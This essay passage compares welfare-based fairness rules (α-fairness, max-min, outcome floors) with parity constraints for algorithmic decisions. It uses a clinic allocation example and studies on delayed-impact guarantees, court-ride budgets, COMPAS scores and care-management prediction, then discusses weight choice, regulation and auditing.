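A clinic has 120 appointments for two groups, A and B, of 200 ill patients each. Treatment cures 60% of those treated in A and 30% in B, perhaps because B's patients arrive at a later stage of illness. A group's welfare is the number of its patients who are cured.

| Rule | Appointments (A, B) | Cured (A, B) | Total cured |
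|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 120, 0 | 72, 0 | 72 |
| α-fairness, α = 0.5 | 80, 40 | 48, 12 | 60 |
| At least 15 cured in each group, then the total | 70, 50 | 42, 15 | 57 |
| α-fairness, α = 1 | 60, 60 | 36, 18 | 54 |
| Max-min | 40, 80 | 24, 24 | 48 |

Demographic parity also gives each group 60 appointments, so here it matches one of the welfare rules, partly because the groups are the same size. If group B had twice as many patients as group A, parity would give it 80 appointments, while the α = 1 rule applied to group totals would still give it 60.

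Weights alone are a clumsy way to help B in this example. If a cure in B counts for less than twice as much as one in A, every appointment still goes to A, and if it counts for more than twice as much, they all go to B. (Real treatments usually help less as a clinic moves on to less suitable patients, which makes the switch more gradual.)

Max-min can greatly reduce the total number of cures. If treatment cured only 3% of B's patients, max-min would require the clinic to give B 114 of the 120 appointments, curing about three people in each group instead of 72 in A. Chen and Hooker describe a compromise that favours the worst-off until the sacrifice becomes too large, then switches to maximising the total. With the limit set at 30 cures, the compromise would give the same result as max-min in the original example and give A every appointment in the 3% version.

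If an objective always rises when either group does better, maximising it can never produce a Pareto-dominated outcome, because the dominating outcome would score higher. Weighted sums with positive weights and α-fairness both meet this condition. Max-min needs a tie-breaker, since its value doesn't change when A loses welfare, as long as A stays ahead of B. The usual fix is to maximise the lowest group's welfare first and then the next lowest.

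The guarantee covers only the parties whose welfare the objective includes. A bank that maximized only approvals would lend to everybody, so the rule has to account for the bank's losses, either in the objective or as a budget constraint.

### A floor on what happens later

Liu and colleagues had to assume how much a default lowers a credit score. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present a method called ELF that learns such effects from records instead. The user chooses a later outcome *I*, such as a person's savings rate two years after applying for a loan, and requires

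E[*I* | group] ≥ τ

for each group. The floor τ might be the group's average under the bank's current model, so that no group does worse than it does now.

ELF trains a candidate model on one part of the bank's records, then uses the rest to estimate what later outcomes would have been under that model. If the old model approved someone it had a 20% chance of approving, and the candidate has an 80% chance of approving her, her outcome counts four times. ELF returns the candidate only if the estimate exceeds the floor by a wide enough margin to keep the chance of a mistake below a set level, such as 10%. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

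Weber and colleagues compared ELF with models trained under five parity constraints, using records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The models predicted who would get a full-time job. In 500 trials, every model that ELF returned met the floors for both Black and white youth, while none of the parity-constrained models met both. With 1,000 records, ELF's accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other models. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model 91% of the time.

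ELF's apparently decisive win rests on synthetic later outcomes. In the main experiment, each person's outcome was 0.9 times the model's prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus a small random amount that didn't depend on the model. A positive prediction therefore always helped, even if it was wrong. Under that formula, the floor in effect requires that neither race's selection rate fall below its current level. The parity constraints don't require this, and even a tiny shortfall counted as a failure. The experiment shows that ELF can enforce a floor, but it is no evidence that parity harms young people leaving care.

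### Tests against parity

A welfare rule will usually do better than other rules when they are all judged by the objective it was designed to maximize. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of this, and also illustrates why someone might want a welfare rule to take gaps between groups into account.

They consider a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could pay for clients' rides to court. A client who misses a hearing may be arrested and jailed. The most efficient policy ranks clients by the increase in their chance of attending per dollar spent. A $10 ride that raises attendance by 20 percentage points beats a $40 ride that raises it by 40, so the policy favours people who live near the courthouse. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away. With a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of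 $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. (The calculation assumes that everyone who gets a ride attends.)

The researchers would let the county put a price on this gap. Its objective is then

average benefit − Σ λ<sub>g</sub> |spending per person in group *g* − average spending per person|,

where a larger λ<sub>g</sub> means a stronger dislike of unequal spending. Unlike a fixed tolerance ε, a price lets the county stop closing the gap when doing so costs too many missed hearings. But the penalty also brings back the possibility of levelling down. With λ set high enough, the formula can score a cut in one group's spending as an improvement even if the other group gets nothing from it.

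Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a population and set λ, the weight on gaps between groups, at 0.01. At that value, demographic parity gave up too many court appearances, while maximising appearances gave too few rides to the group that benefited less. Both findings depend on the choice of λ, and a county that disliked gaps more would have preferred a policy closer to parity. Handing out rides at random was worse than demographic parity at any value of λ, because it gave the groups equal rates of rides but achieved fewer appearances than choosing the people in each group who would benefit most.

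Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran a more informative test with the COMPAS data. They estimated how a risk score above 4 affects the time a defendant spends in jail, then compared three sets of scores: the actual scores; the same scores lowered by one point for every Black defendant and raised by one point for every white defendant; and scores that were high for exactly the people who went on to reoffend.

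| Scores | Scored above 4 (Black, white) | Reoffended, among those above 4 (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by one point | 49%, 47% | 67%, 55% | 49.1, 36.9 |
| Actual | 59%, 35% | 64%, 60% | 53.0, 29.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 52%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 65.9, 42.9 |

Each row comes closer to equal precision than the one before, but the racial gap in jail time grows from 12 days to 23 or more. An auditor who relied on equal precision would have rejected the scores with the smallest gap in jail time. Relying on demographic parity would have led to the opposite choice, because the shifted scores come close to satisfying it.

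The shifted scores cut average jail time by about 4 days for Black defendants and raise it by about 7 for white defendants, and the overall average rises by 0.7 days. A rule that minimises total jail time would therefore keep the actual scores, while a max-min rule, which gives priority to the racial group with the worse average, would shift them. Neither rule counts harm to the victims of any further crimes. The estimates also assume that, among defendants with the same race, sex, age, record and type of charge, differences in score were unrelated to how long they would have spent in jail anyway. Kasy and Abebe call this a strong assumption.

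Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ways of training a model whose predictions feed into a welfare rule. They used patient data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of care-management programmes. The model predicts how much each patient would gain from care, and an α-fairness rule with α = 2 then divides a limited budget among them. The parity method penalises the model for making larger errors about one racial group than about the other. The welfare loss below is the shortfall compared with allocating care with perfect knowledge.

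| What the model was trained for | Welfare loss, simple linear model | Welfare loss, larger neural network | Racial disparity in errors, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.3% | 13.9% | 21.2 |
| Accuracy and equal errors | 17.9% | 14.2% | 20.6 |
| Welfare | 22.9% | 12.9% | 71.0 |
| Welfare and accuracy | 13.0% | 12.9% | 27.3 |

With the larger network, training for equal errors did not improve welfare, and the model trained only for welfare had the most unequal errors. But the differences in welfare were small and disappeared at α = 0.5 and α = 1.5. With the simple model, training only for welfare gave the worst result of the four. Adding accuracy to the training objective fixed this, so a designer with a weak model should still train for accuracy too.

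This welfare objective did not use race. Wang and Chen designed a version of α-fairness that accounts for groups, but they note that it reduces to the ordinary individual version at α = 2. The researchers also used chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs to calculate how much each patient would benefit from care, and did not observe whether care helped.

### Someone has to choose the weights

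*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) names three obstacles to choosing actions by their outcomes: uncertainty about effects, disagreement about values, and the difficulty of adding up different people's welfare. The last two make a large difference in the clinic's table, where all five rules aim at welfare but give group B anywhere from 0 to 80 appointments.

Choosing a welfare formula can also settle a moral question without anyone noticing. Chen and Hooker tested their approach on German credit data, in which an ordinary model approved 70% of younger applicants and 82% of older ones. They measured an applicant's welfare as *pd*, where *p* is the chance of repaying and *d* is the size of the loan. Maximising total welfare favoured older applicants, while α-fairness with α = 1, which maximises the sum of log *pd*, brought the groups closer together. But log *pd* equals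 log *p* + log *d*, and the bank can't change *p*, so the best loan sizes under α = 1 don't depend on the chance of repaying. Everyone gets the same amount unless they asked for less. A bank might adopt α = 1 as a moderate compromise without realising this.

The usual reply is that parity constraints contain value judgements too, and that a welfare rule at least makes them explicit, so a designer can ask people what they want. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed 136 Americans a version of the court-ride problem in which half the residents were Black and lived farther from the courthouse on average. Most respondents would accept more people going to jail in order to give more rides to Black clients. Their preferred allocations varied widely, but Democrats and Republicans both chose, on average, to give about 50% of rides to Black clients, which is demographic parity. The researchers take the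 disagreement as a reason not to impose one rule everywhere, though parity may be a reasonable starting point for a county without its own survey.

Asking people about weights doesn't settle who asks them or who acts on the answer. Kasy and Abebe argue that most fairness metrics take the decision maker's goal as given. If an employer could predict productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit, its decisions would satisfy equal precision no matter how unequal the results were.

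Equalizing precision can hurt the poorer group, as a small case adapted from one of their examples shows. Groups A and B each have one qualified and one unqualified worker. A subsidy for hiring from B leads a firm to hire both workers in B and only the qualified one in A, so its precision is 100% in A and 50% in B. When the subsidy ends, the firm drops the unqualified worker in B, and precision becomes 100% in both groups. If the workers in B were poorer to begin with, the firm equalized precision by cutting a job from the poorer group.

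A welfare measure would include that loss. But Kasy and Abebe think looking at welfare and inequality also leaves out who sets the objective and why. They want people to ask who owns the data and who chose the goal, and they infer from a system's decisions whose welfare it implicitly favours. A bank that switched from equal opportunity to α-fairness would still decide which outcomes count and the value of α, and its applicants would have no more say than before. Narayanan (2026) likewise argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that assessing harm requires examining the organisation and politics around an algorithm.

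### Effects that nobody has seen

A bank that has never lent to anyone with a credit score below 600 has no record of how such loans turn out. ELF can't estimate how they would, because its reweighting works only if the old model had some chance of making each decision the new one might make. It also works only if decisions still affect people as they did when the bank collected its records. If the outcome takes two years to observe, the newest usable decisions are already two years old.

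Errors in estimated benefits can hurt either group, depending on the rule. Suppose the clinic believes that treatment cures 15% of B's patients, but the true figure is 30%. A max-min rule would then give B 96 appointments and A only 24. The clinic would actually cure 29 people in B and 14 in A, so the worst-off group would get 14 cures instead of the 24 it would get with the correct estimate. If the clinic instead maximised total cures and underestimated B's cure rate enough, it would give A appointments that would cure more people in B.

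The direct solution is a trial that assigns some decisions at random. If each kind of person may respond differently, the number of participants that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of kinds of people multiplied by the number of options, and halving the acceptable error quadruples it. Adding a preference about gaps in spending doesn't raise the number, because the county can work out how much a policy spends on each group without a trial. They also propose trials that shift people towards the better option as results come in, which did more for participants in their simulations. Random assignment is easy to defend for rides to court, but harder for loans to people who will probably default, because a default can harm them.

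Parity metrics based on error rates also depend on unobserved outcomes, but demographic parity does not, which is an advantage when the data are poor.

### What a regulator can check

A regulator can compute selection rates from a list of decisions. To check a claim about welfare, it would have to examine a causal model and a set of weights, and a firm could adjust either until the result looked good. Lawmakers tend to choose measures that are easy to state. For example, a 2019 Idaho bill that never passed would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups.

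In Kasy and Abebe's procedure, an auditor first chooses an outcome and a measure of welfare or inequality, then estimates how much the decision changes that measure for people with given features. The auditor multiplies this effect by the change in each person's chance of the decision and averages over everyone to get the approximate impact of replacing one algorithm with another. If a new rule moves 10 of every 100 people from no training to training, and training raises their yearly earnings by $2,000, average yearly earnings rise by $200. The $2,000 estimate has to come from a trial or a convincing comparison.

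A floor avoids much of this difficulty when the outcome is observable. To check that screening software finds at least 90% of cancers in each group, a regulator needs only the data it would use to check equal opportunity. But a firm could comply by sending every patient for a biopsy, so the regulator would also need to limit false alarms.

A floor doesn't limit gaps above it. If the software found 99% of cancers in A and 90% in B, it would meet the floor. Maximizing the total, α-fairness or max-min can also leave large gaps when B is hard to help. Some people will accept that, because closing the gap would then mean doing less for A without doing much for B. Others agree with O'Neill that inequality can damage how people live together, and they think the objective should penalize the gap, with a weight like λ.

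### Finding a problem and looking for its cause

Anyone who chooses decisions by their consequences still needs a way to notice when a system is failing one group. Gaps between groups in selection and error rates are easy to compute and often the first sign of such a failure. But the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* warns that these gaps are poor evidence of discrimination, because error rates can differ even when a bank treats equally risky people the same way.

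Consider a bank with accurate scores that lends to everyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying. In group A, 50 people have a 90% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. In group B, 50 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. The bank approves half of each group. Its false positive rate is 10% in A and 31% in B, only because B's approved borrowers are closer to the threshold.

A similar gap could have a much worse cause. The same paper describes a bank that bases its scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If people of different races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are accurate on average for each race. But the bank turns away many creditworthy minority applicants because of where they live. An auditor could find a low true positive rate for minorities both at this bank and at an honest bank whose minority applicants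 are mostly borderline.

The auditor therefore has to look further. Three of the four recommendations in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* suggest where: whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group, whether the model predicts the right thing, and whether the training data are adequate. (The remaining recommendation is to face the trade-offs openly.)

In Broward County, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a court that uses the same cut-off for both holds women to a stricter standard. Correcting the score for this difference would let the court detain fewer people, especially women, with no loss of public safety.

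Other causes call for other remedies. The bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood should start using income and credit history. A hospital that predicts spending when it cares about illness should change what it predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. If the auditor finds only that more of group B's applicants are close calls, the scores may need no correction, although someone might still ask why B's applicants are in a weaker position.

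Using a constraint to force the gap to zero bypasses the search for its cause and makes later searches harder. Suppose the neighbourhood bank lowers its threshold for minority applicants until the true positive rates match. It still can't tell a careful borrower from a reckless one on the same street, and the gap that could have revealed this problem is gone.
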